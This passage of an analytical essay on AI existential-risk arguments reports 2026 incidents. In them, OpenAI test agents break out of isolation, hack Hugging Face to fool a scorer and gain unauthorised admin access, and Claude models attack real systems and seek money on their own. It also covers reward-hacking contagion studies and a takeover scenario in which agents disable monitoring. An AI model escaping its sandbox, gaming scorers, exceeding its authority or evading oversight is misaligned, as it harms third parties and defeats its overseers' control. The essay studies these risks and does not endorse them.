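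OpenAI had shelved an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Reuters reported that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, with more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Two months later its successor had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Developers hope to fix such faults this way, by finding them in testing and holding the model back, and the episode counts against any version of premise 4 on which training cannot be improved. But a low rate in tests is only partly reassuring, given how differently Claude Opus 4 behaved when it wrote that it was being tested. A rate of 0.8 per cent would still mean 8,000 cheats in every million tasks.

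### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flag-finding exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exchanged messages and reached the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No person had told them to do any of this. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, although one of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May.

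Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

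Many of the agents had tasks they could not do honestly. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93 per cent of the exercises mentioned on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and came to believe that the scorer would also check how they got the flag.

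According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Both agree that the agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI's version did not make the check they expected. The attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI also reviewed how it had trained the model. Over one training run, attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common, and training rewarded them. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. This is fairly direct evidence for premise 4, because OpenAI wanted good solutions but rewarded passing marks, and the model learned to pursue passing marks.

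The incident also supports a modest form of premise 5. The agents collected passwords, access and information that no exercise had mentioned, and some gathered anything that might be generally useful to the group. But some agents ended their own runs, giving up their chance of passing, so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. OpenAI's account mentions no agent that resisted when the company began stopping the runs. If survival were as important to these systems as Bostrom's list suggests, we would expect them to protect their runs and resist being stopped.

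Some of the agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. One recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" without the authority to do so. In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

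The outside investigation had serious limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model, and relied heavily on other AI models to read the transcripts. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, a model that had played a small part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the cuts it marks.

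### Claude on the open internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model gained access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

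The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on, in two cases after deciding that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then rejected that possibility, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was not part of the exercise.

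Mythos 5 also provides a small example of an instrumental goal. Its plan required an account on a public website. The account required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number. These failed, and it found an email provider that did not require one. Nobody had given it the goal of getting money, and it stopped trying once it had another way to get an email address.

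Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the research model, but it is too generous to Opus 4.7, which had the relevant information and continued anyway.

A fourth case is harder to explain by a belief that the environment was simulated. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that in January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to stop its assigned task and went into other people's systems. SecurityWeek reports that it gained administrator-level access, changed account settings to make one system easier to reach, and read personal information about one individual. It stopped only when its computing budget ran out. SecurityWeek adds that the model took the system to be part of the exercise but never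 described the environment as a simulation in its recorded reasoning. If so, it was wrong about what it was allowed to attack rather than about whether the target was real.

Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the four incidents came from tests built by the same partner. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because very few of those transcripts can have offered a comparable opportunity. The cases are not isolated within the industry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

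### Telling the three readings apart

Error is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can correct the mistake and see whether the behaviour changes. Correcting it ended the resistance in DeepMind's version of the shutdown experiment, and Anthropic's research model stopped once it corrected itself. The explanation does not work for Opus 4.7, or for the Hugging Face attackers, who wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised and then did it. Those agents were mistaken about the scorer, but that mistake only determined what they tried to find out. Given what they believed, the attack was a sensible way to get a passing mark, so it involved both error and the pursuit of a means to an end.

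Imitation is harder to rule out. In the same LessWrong discussion, a reader noticed that the incident resembled "The Terrarium", a story on the forum. In both, agents use emotional language to press one another into sacrificing themselves. No one has shown that the model was exposed to the story or that the story affected the agents' behaviour.

There is much better evidence about agents imitating one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with no examples on display, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier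 seen a cheat accepted and 32 per cent among those that had not. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Copying could therefore explain why hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack so quickly. It can't explain the agent that started the message board, or the 33 per cent that cheated without an example to copy. Those agents might still have been drawing on human writing, but a language model absorbs most of its human text before the stage of training in which OpenAI saw the probing increase, which suggests that reward was a large part of the cause. The concentration of activity on exercises that no model had ever solved also suggests this. The best overall explanation of the Hugging Face incident seems to be that the agents were seeking a means to complete their tasks, although this does not account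 well for agents that sacrificed their own results. Some of those believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, and so had little to lose.

Much of this depends on what the models wrote while working, which is an imperfect guide to why they acted. AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning.

Researchers could settle the matter by running the same model again with one thing changed. They could give it exercises it can solve, tell it how the scorer really works, or retrain it without stories about rogue AI. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and examine their training data. OpenAI has closed off access to the model that did most of the damage, so nobody can do this for now.

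### The step to catastrophe

Thorstad breaks the argument from experiments into three steps: some present systems resist shutdown in some situations; some future systems will do so too, unless developers intervene substantially; and some of those will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects few people to contest the first two steps, but finds little support for the third. The shutdown experiment involved no serious harm, and a catastrophe would greatly hinder many of the goals that an AI might have. The incidents of 2026 involved real harm, so they give the third step slightly more support. Even during the attack, however, agents rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, because they considered it manipulative. Agents show such restraint inconsistently, but it makes a break-in weaker evidence of what the same agents would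 do with more at stake.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. Cotra expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then disable its monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company's research, while governments and armies grow dependent on the same systems. This route is possible, but the incident demonstrated only its beginning. Calling the incident halfway to a takeover assumes that the remaining steps are about as hard as the ones already taken.

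Premise 6, that a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over humanity, is about machines far more capable than these agents. Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. Suppose a believer in premise 6 and a sceptic had each given an 80 per cent chance to AI agents breaking into a company by 2026 and getting caught. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so by Bayes' rule the incident should not change either one's mind about premise 6. Believers never claimed that agents at this level could win, so it doesn't count against them that the agents misjudged the scorer and got in one another's way. Nor does it count against sceptics that the agents beat the defences of two technology companies, since sceptics never claimed that computers were safe from hackers.

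The incidents partly conflict with MIRI's account of why humanity gets no second try. MIRI expects an AI with bad goals to behave well while it is weak, but these systems misbehaved while they were weak. In Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. Present systems therefore seem more likely to cheat recklessly on tests than to hide bad goals and wait, and people are seeing some of the early failures that engineers learn from. Cotra worries that this may not last, because the agents were already researching how to falsify their own records, and agents that did so to fool people would give much less warning.

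## What are the mathematical limits on any optimiser?

Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage, but some results in mathematics and physics hold for every optimiser, however capable. Sceptics infer from them that many things are beyond any intelligence, and some go on to argue that a takeover would fail. Most of the results are sound, but they usually rule out less than people think.

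### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, and we count all eight possible arrangements equally. Someone who opens one box finds a prize in 4 of the 8 arrangements. Opening a second box raises this to 6, and opening the third raises it to 7. The order makes no difference, even if the searcher chooses the second box after looking in the first, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

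Across all possible problems, whatever an optimiser gains on some it must lose on others. As Gyges points out, this would matter only if the problems we care about were a random draw from all possible problems. Real problems have structure, and solutions that work tend to resemble one another, so the trade-off does not show that a general-purpose optimiser is impossible, though some people conclude that it does.

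A little structure in a problem can make searching it much faster. Suppose a searcher wants to find the highest of 1,024 positions in a row, each with a hidden height. If the heights are random, checking positions one by one takes about 512 attempts on average. If the heights rise to a single summit and then fall, the searcher can compare two neighbours in the middle and discard the half on the downhill side. Ten such comparisons find the summit. This method works very well when there is a single summit, but averaged over all possible arrangements of heights it is no better than guessing.

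In *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*, Häggström (2015) finds the same assumption of a world without structure in the work of William Dembski, an intelligent design advocate who tried to prove Darwinian evolution impossible.

The theorems show that an optimiser can't succeed through cleverness alone. It also needs some information about the world it works in, either learned or built in by its designers. That is a real constraint, but human engineers work under it too.

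### Hard problems and good-enough answers

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Its standard example is 3-SAT, a version of the logical-formula puzzle that posed a problem for measuring optimisation power in bits. It is like drawing up a guest list from a pile of demands such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol", where the host must satisfy at least one part of every demand. With 100 possible guests there are 2¹⁰⁰ lists, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

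Checking one proposed list, however, is quick. NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class where it can quickly find one. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so are many problems in scheduling, routing and planning. Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no quick method exists for these problems, but nobody has proved it.

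The NP-hardness of planning does not rule out a superintelligence that plans well. NP-hardness concerns methods that solve every case exactly, including the worst, and many of the cases that people meet are much easier. SAT is also NP-hard, yet Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) tell their students in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that programs often solve SAT formulas very efficiently in practice, although some practical cases still take exponential time.

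An approximate answer may also be good enough. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other, and wants to hire as few as possible. Finding the smallest number is NP-hard. (Computer scientists call the problem vertex cover.) But there is a simple method that never uses more than twice the minimum:

1. Pick any corridor that has no guard at either end.
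2. Post guards at both ends.
3. Repeat until every corridor has a guard.

No two corridors picked this way share a junction, so even the best arrangement needs a separate guard for each, and the method uses two.

Approximation also has limits. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow used this problem as an example, explaining that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below 2 was also NP-hard if an assumption called the Unique Games Conjecture was true. The conjecture was true, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that an AI proof of it was among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Unless P equals NP, no optimiser has a quick method that guarantees, for every possible museum, at most 1.9 times the minimum number of guards. An optimiser could still do much better in most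 museums.

NP-hardness is therefore a good reason to think that a superintelligence would sometimes miss the best plan. But the same problems are hard for people too, so NP-hardness is no reason to think that a superintelligence's plans would be worse than ours.

### The hypothesis that fell

Nobody knows how to prove most claims that a problem is hard without relying on assumptions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, a 2026 paper on two such problems, describes such proofs for general computers as far beyond current techniques. Researchers instead assume that a few central problems are hard and show what follows. In 2016 Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident in the stronger assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

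One of the most widely used is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, there is some constant c above zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra guests would double this minimum for the host. According to a stronger version, SETH, as clauses get longer and each demand has more parts, the growth rate of the best possible method's running time gets as close as you like to that of trying every combination.

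Both are false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it independently. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Both companies produced formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who had worked with ChatGPT but said the main ideas were their own.

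According to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new running time is 2 raised to the power of

(a constant) × n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. Trying everything takes 2ⁿ steps, so the saving depends on how far log log n ÷ √(log n) falls below 1. It falls very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and pretending that the constant is 1, we get:

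| Number of variables | log log n ÷ √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) | 0.5 |
| 2¹⁰²⁴ | 0.31 |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even on this generous assumption the exponent has only halved by the time there are nearly as many variables as atoms. The real constants are far worse. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026) improved Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, and estimates that the improved version would start to beat existing methods on general formulas at about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables, which is more than any computer will ever hold.

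The refutation has little practical effect on what an AI can compute, but it removes the support for a large body of theory. Fortnow's example is cliques, groups of people who all know one another. ETH implied that, as k grows, no method for finding a clique of k people could be much faster than checking every group of that size. SETH implied that certain comparisons between long lists of data could not be much faster than comparing every pair. These conclusions may still be true, but they need a new argument.

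For some problems, the conclusion itself no longer holds. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among the problems that now have faster algorithms in theory. It reports no known gain for several related problems, including some where the chosen points must form a connected network. Fortnow adds that the algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating a route into a 3-SAT formula creates too many extra variables.

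*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many old results still hold, in a slightly weaker form, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. For a million variables and c = 0.99, n^c is about 870,000, so a problem that was hopeless under ETH usually remains hopeless.

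William Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, reports in its post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic refuted ETH and two assumptions about everyday-sized problems. One of the two was that no method could decide whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. The new method takes about n^1.9992 steps, which for a million numbers saves roughly 1 per cent, before counting overheads.

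Gasarch had earlier written down his reasons for believing these three assumptions. His first reason for each was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and AI has now shown that this was poor evidence in all three cases. He gives the same reason for thinking that P and NP differ, but he also has a better one, which is that a quick method for 3-SAT would give quick methods for every problem in NP. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow says that none of OpenAI's October results brings an answer closer.

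Fortnow also thinks that whether P = NP matters less in practice than it once seemed to. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP could collect all seven Millennium Prizes, by using the resulting algorithm to find the other six proofs. AI systems now find proofs of famous theorems without any such algorithm. Apart from breaking codes, he struggles to name a real-world task that still needs P = NP. Even a superintelligence could not break a code if the assumption behind it is true and its users make no mistakes. But AI refuted several unproved assumptions in a single month, so sceptics should be careful about treating any such assumption as a permanent limit on AI.

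### Can a machine learn to be human-like?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that it would need an impossible amount of computation. As Gyges summarises the core of their argument, even a fifteen-minute conversation could lead to any of about 10²⁷⁰ different situations, and no learner could see more than a tiny fraction of them.

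Gyges replies that this is another counting argument. Almost all of those conversations are nonsense that nobody would produce, and the sensible ones resemble one another, so a learner can generalise from the ones it has seen. The argument would also rule out phone autocorrect, which does better than chance without examining every possible sentence.

This criticism is informal, but it identifies what a sound proof would have to establish. The proof would have to show that human behaviour is too complicated to learn, not just that some imaginable pattern of behaviour is, and this requires a precise definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for what particular learning systems are good at learning. Unless it does both, the result is compatible with machines that learn to converse very well, and by 2026 such machines are in everyday use.

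Even a correct proof would do little to weaken the case for existential risk, because an AI doesn't have to resemble a human mind to outperform one at research or strategy.

### The Library of Turing

Another argument from hardness is about the search for a superintelligence, so it bears on premise 1, that AI will not stop at the human level. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt made it in *The Monster in the Library of Turing*, a review of Bostrom's book. Häggström quotes it at length and considers it much better than most criticism of Bostrom.

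The library in the title contains every possible computer program up to 10²⁰ characters long. Husfeldt accepts that the human brain is probably far from the best possible arrangement of matter for thinking, and that a program could do what a brain does. So the library must contain a superintelligent program. But most of the programs are gibberish. With 128 characters to choose from, there are about 2 to the power of 7 × 10²⁰ programs of the maximum length, and no amount of computing power could search them one by one.

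Husfeldt accepts that better ways to search may exist. Evolution produced the human brain through small improvements, so some path through the library must lead to it. But he argues that we do not know how to recognise or follow that path, and that after decades of research on algorithms we still have nothing better than exhaustive search for many problems that look simple. He also thought machine learning was unlikely to be the way.

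Häggström agrees that P and NP probably differ, but doesn't see why this should stop anyone from finding a superintelligent program. If the library had no structure, people could not write useful programs. Programmers can imitate evolution's small steps, and can also use their intelligence to make large jumps that evolution could not.

They also disagreed about simulating a brain. Bostrom had written that once engineers could simulate small pieces of brain, the rest would be a matter of scaling up, and Husfeldt replied that scaling was the problem. In the comments under Häggström's post, Husfeldt explained that he did not mean exponential growth. He estimated that simulating Einstein would take 100 billion computers even if the work grew only with the square of the number of neurons. Another commenter objected that each neuron has only about a thousand connections, so a simulation need not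 consider every pair. With the usual figure of 10¹⁴ connections and Husfeldt's other assumptions, the estimate falls to about ten million computers. Husfeldt stressed that nobody knows how to describe what a neuron does, so neither number means much, but the difference shows how much such an estimate depends on how the neurons are connected.

Evidence since 2015 favours Häggström. Training a neural network follows a path of small improvements through the library, and it has produced systems that prove theorems Husfeldt's colleagues could not. No publicly known system is a superintelligence, so the path might still end before it reaches one. But Husfeldt's general point, that the library is too large to search blindly, gives no reason to expect the path to end at any particular place.

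### Chaos

The limits so far concern computation. Chaos would remain a problem even for an optimiser with unlimited computing power, because its predictions would still depend on how precisely the system can be measured.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is e₀ and errors double every T days. After t days the error is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)

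If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, we can set e(t) equal to E and solve for t. The result is the prediction horizon:

horizon = T × log₂(E/e₀)

Because the initial error appears inside a logarithm, making the measurements k times more accurate extends the forecast by only T × log₂(k) days, where T is the number of days the error takes to double. A forecast that starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, doubles its error daily and becomes useless at 3.2 degrees lasts five days. Halving the initial error adds one day.

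| Improvement in measurement | Initial error (degrees) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5 days |
| 10 times | 0.01 | 8 days |
| 1,000 times | 0.0001 | 15 days |
| 1 million times | 0.0000001 | 25 days |

A millionfold improvement in measurement precision adds about 20 days to a forecast, and the next adds only another 20. Precision cannot keep improving for ever, because heat makes molecules jostle and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing exactly both where a particle is and how fast it is moving. Weather forecasts currently do worse than historical averages after about ten days. A superintelligence could extend that range, but it could not predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year.

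The sceptics' most secure argument is that for some tasks even the best possible performance is not very good, and beyond a certain point more intelligence will not help. This applies even to a superintelligence with any amount of memory and thinking time, limited only by the laws of physics.

How much this matters depends on the doubling time. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but the errors take millions of years to grow, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. It also depends on what the forecaster wants to know, because the statistics of a chaotic system are often stable even when its details are not. Anyone can forecast that Cairo will be hotter than Oslo next July, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day that month. In worse cases, the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, or tiny differences at the start can determine which of several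 patterns the system settles into.

Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies microscopic noise enough to change what a person does. If it does, no AI could predict someone's exact thoughts weeks in advance, and copying a brain in software would be much harder than optimists expect.

The second consequence matters less than it may seem, because the developers of today's AI did not copy a brain. Also, people can do things reliably, such as landing on the moon, and unpredictable noise can't explain a reliable ability. If a mind benefits from randomness, a program can use a random number generator.

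### Computational irreducibility

Chaos limits prediction only because measurements are imperfect. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram has emphasised another limit, computational irreducibility, which applies even when someone knows the starting point and the rules exactly. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step.

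A lamp that switches on and off every second is reducible. To know its state after a million seconds, we only have to ask whether a million is even. Wolfram's favourite contrast is Rule 30, which starts with a single black cell in an endless row of white ones. Each new row depends on the row above. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell below takes the colour of the left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour to the left-hand neighbour. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are:

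| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 3 | 11001 |
| 4 | 1101111 |
| 5 | 110010001 |

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and continues without any obvious pattern. Wolfram argues that finding the colour of its millionth cell requires working through the rows. He thinks irreducibility is common in nature and that simple rules are often enough to produce it. If he is right, no formula exists for the outcome of many processes, so a superintelligence could not use one to predict them.

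Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but a machine can still predict a process by simulating it faster than it happens, provided that the machine knows the rules and the starting point. Computing a million rows of Rule 30, for example, takes about a trillion simple steps, which a modern computer can do quickly. For real processes, the machine usually won't know the starting point well enough, but then the limit comes from chaos or ignorance rather than irreducibility. Wolfram also holds that irreducible processes contain "pockets of reducibility", features that follow simple laws. The pressure of a gas is one, although the path of each molecule is very complicated. Science consists largely of finding such pockets, and a superintelligence might well find more than we have.

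In November 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed AI risk for about four hours on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. Wolfram accepted that AI carries risks, but questioned whether it would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. Irreducibility does not settle that disagreement, because it limits both how well an AI can predict the world and how well people can predict an AI. If the only way to learn what a machine will do is to run it, nobody can check it completely in advance, which is more a reason to share Yudkowsky's worry than to dismiss it.

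A result can be predictable even when the details leading to it are not. In Yudkowsky's example, someone playing chess against Deep Blue can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. An optimiser may likewise be confident of a result without being able to calculate how everything around it will behave.

### Predicting and steering

An optimiser can often control a system that it can't predict, by watching what the system does and correcting it. Suppose someone is balancing a long stick on one hand, that any lean doubles every second, and that the person can see and correct the lean to within a millimetre.

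| Time | Lean if nobody corrects it | Largest lean with a correction every second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 5 seconds | 32 mm | 2 mm |
| 10 seconds | about 1 metre | 2 mm |
| 1 minute | the stick fell long ago | 2 mm |

Each correction leaves an error of at most one millimetre, which grows to two before the next correction, so the person can keep the stick upright without predicting more than a second ahead. Nobody could predict where the hand will be after a minute, because that depends on dozens of tiny wobbles that have not happened yet, but it's easy to predict that the stick will still be upright.

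Exponential growth can even help with steering. If a deviation of one millimetre grows to a metre in ten seconds, then so does a push of one millimetre, so a well-chosen nudge can have a large effect with very little effort. This works only within the prediction horizon, because the person must know the stick's position to about a millimetre to choose the nudge.

Another approach is to choose plans that don't depend on the forecast. A builder puts a roof on a house without knowing which days next year will be wet. Good pinball players try to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, rather than calculate its path through a dozen bumpers.

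Feedback works only if corrections are strong enough and come quickly compared with the error's doubling time. If the person balancing the stick could look only once every ten seconds, a one-millimetre error would grow to a metre by the next look. The corrections must also continue, since the stick falls soon after the person walks away. An opponent who wanted the stick to fall could watch just as closely and cancel each correction. The opponent would need to be about as quick and strong as the person balancing it, but wouldn't need to be as clever.

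## Would real-world complexity stop a superintelligence?

If an AI tried to take over the world, humans could watch what it did and try to undo it. Many sceptics think any machine would lose this contest, because the world is so complicated and so much of it would be outside the machine's control. They are disputing premise 6, the claim that a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage. The obstacles they describe are practical, so no theorem can settle whether a superintelligence could overcome them.

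### Four obstacles in combination

Dean Ball, in *2023*, gives one of the best statements of this view. Ball is a former adviser on AI in the Trump White House, and the essay, from 2026, takes its title from the year in which he formed his opinions. He concedes a great deal. He expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within ten years, and his argument does not depend on anyone aligning them. Even a hostile superintelligence with no safeguards to hold it back would fail, he argues, because it would run into four obstacles:

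- **Capital.** It would need money and equipment that it does not start with.
- **Unpredictable systems.** It would have to deal with things like economies and living cells, which even a superintelligence would find hard to predict.
- **Hidden knowledge.** Some of what it needed to know would be secret, or nobody would have written it down.
- **Human checks.** It would keep meeting organisations and procedures in which people have to approve what happens.

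Ball's arguments rest on a distinction between intelligence, which he defines as the ability to find patterns in data, and knowledge. He imagines Aristotle bringing up a baby who is certain to have an IQ of 1,000. Ball doubts that the child would go on to invent all of modern science, because most interesting facts about the universe do not follow from first principles. For the same reason he rejects Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligence could work out the theory of relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. He also rejects the idea that it could rapidly master molecular engineering and use it to take over the world. Ball writes that he would support a ban on AI development if he thought an AI could master molecular engineering overnight.

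*LessWrong* readers soon replied. *What if superintelligence is just weak* argues that the case for AI risk does not depend on the falling apple, since an AI only has to be better than people to defeat them, not all-powerful or all-knowing. How much better depends on the kind of contest. Suppose two players repeatedly bet £1 at even odds, and one of them wins 51 per cent of the time.

| Number of bets | Chance that the better player is ahead |
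|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The better player can't predict the outcome of any single bet but is almost sure to be ahead in the end. The same would be true of an AI that gained influence through thousands of small decisions, for example in business, but an AI that had to stake everything on one surprise attack would have only the odds in the first row of the table.

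Ball relies on the combination of obstacles rather than on any single one. That is sensible, because chances multiply. An AI with an even and independent chance of getting past each of the four obstacles would get past them all about 6 per cent of the time. But the chances are not independent, since an AI with plenty of money could buy secrets and pay people to approve things without checking them. It might also be able to try again, depending on how many failures people would overlook. With three tries at each obstacle, the 6 per cent becomes 59 per cent.

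### Money and secrets

Capital looks like the weakest obstacle. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, an item-by-item reply to Ball's list, gives two examples of AI systems acquiring resources. While Alibaba-linked researchers were training an agent called ROME, it broke out of its test environment and used idle processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Another system, Truth Terminal, came to hold more than a million dollars in cryptocurrency after promoting a token on social media. These sums are small for conquering the world, but human thieves have taken far more. The largest cryptocurrency theft so far, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *AI #193*, cost the exchange Binance billions of dollars.

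Hidden knowledge is a more serious difficulty. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Taiwanese law forbids it from publishing some of what it knows. Other knowledge is spread across the organisation, and no single employee could write it down.

Ball takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well. The planner would need to know what millions of people each know about their own trades, customers and neighbourhoods, and they could never fully report it. Prices let people coordinate without anyone collecting those facts. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms everywhere use less of it without having to know why.

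Hayek's argument is strong against an AI that tries to plan the world's economy from a data centre, but weaker against one that uses markets as everybody else does, because it could buy chips without knowing how to make them. An AI could also run as millions of copies, each working in a different firm. The copies would pick up local knowledge much as employees do, although they would then have the planner's problem of putting it together.

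Part of the reply to Ball is that people often steal secrets or give them away. The Soviet Union had at least eight spies in the Manhattan Project. In 2025 TSMC caught nine of its engineers, who had taken more than 1,000 photographs of confidential diagrams for its newest process. Staff in Samsung's chip division put source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT within three weeks of getting permission to use it. In a 2026 survey, 48 per cent of employees admitted uploading sensitive company or customer information to chatbots.

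These examples show that written secrets leak, but they are weaker evidence that unwritten knowledge does, since a thousand photographs would not capture it. Even with its spies, the Soviet Union needed a huge industrial effort and did not test a bomb until 1949. Still, TSMC trains new engineers every year, so newcomers can learn its unwritten knowledge by working alongside people who have it. An AI could learn it the same way, but that would take time, and the company would have to agree to employ it.

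### Getting past people, or starting inside

In the fourth obstacle, Ball assumes that the AI is an outsider. According to the item-by-item reply, human checks would fail in any case, because the checkers might not realise they were dealing with a superintelligence, and it could influence thousands of them at once. In the reply's analogy, human oversight is a prison whose inmate is cleverer than all the guards and architects combined. This somewhat understates what a prison can do, since locks also hold clever people. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to each side, because early warnings did not prevent the attack, but people uncovered it and stopped the agents.

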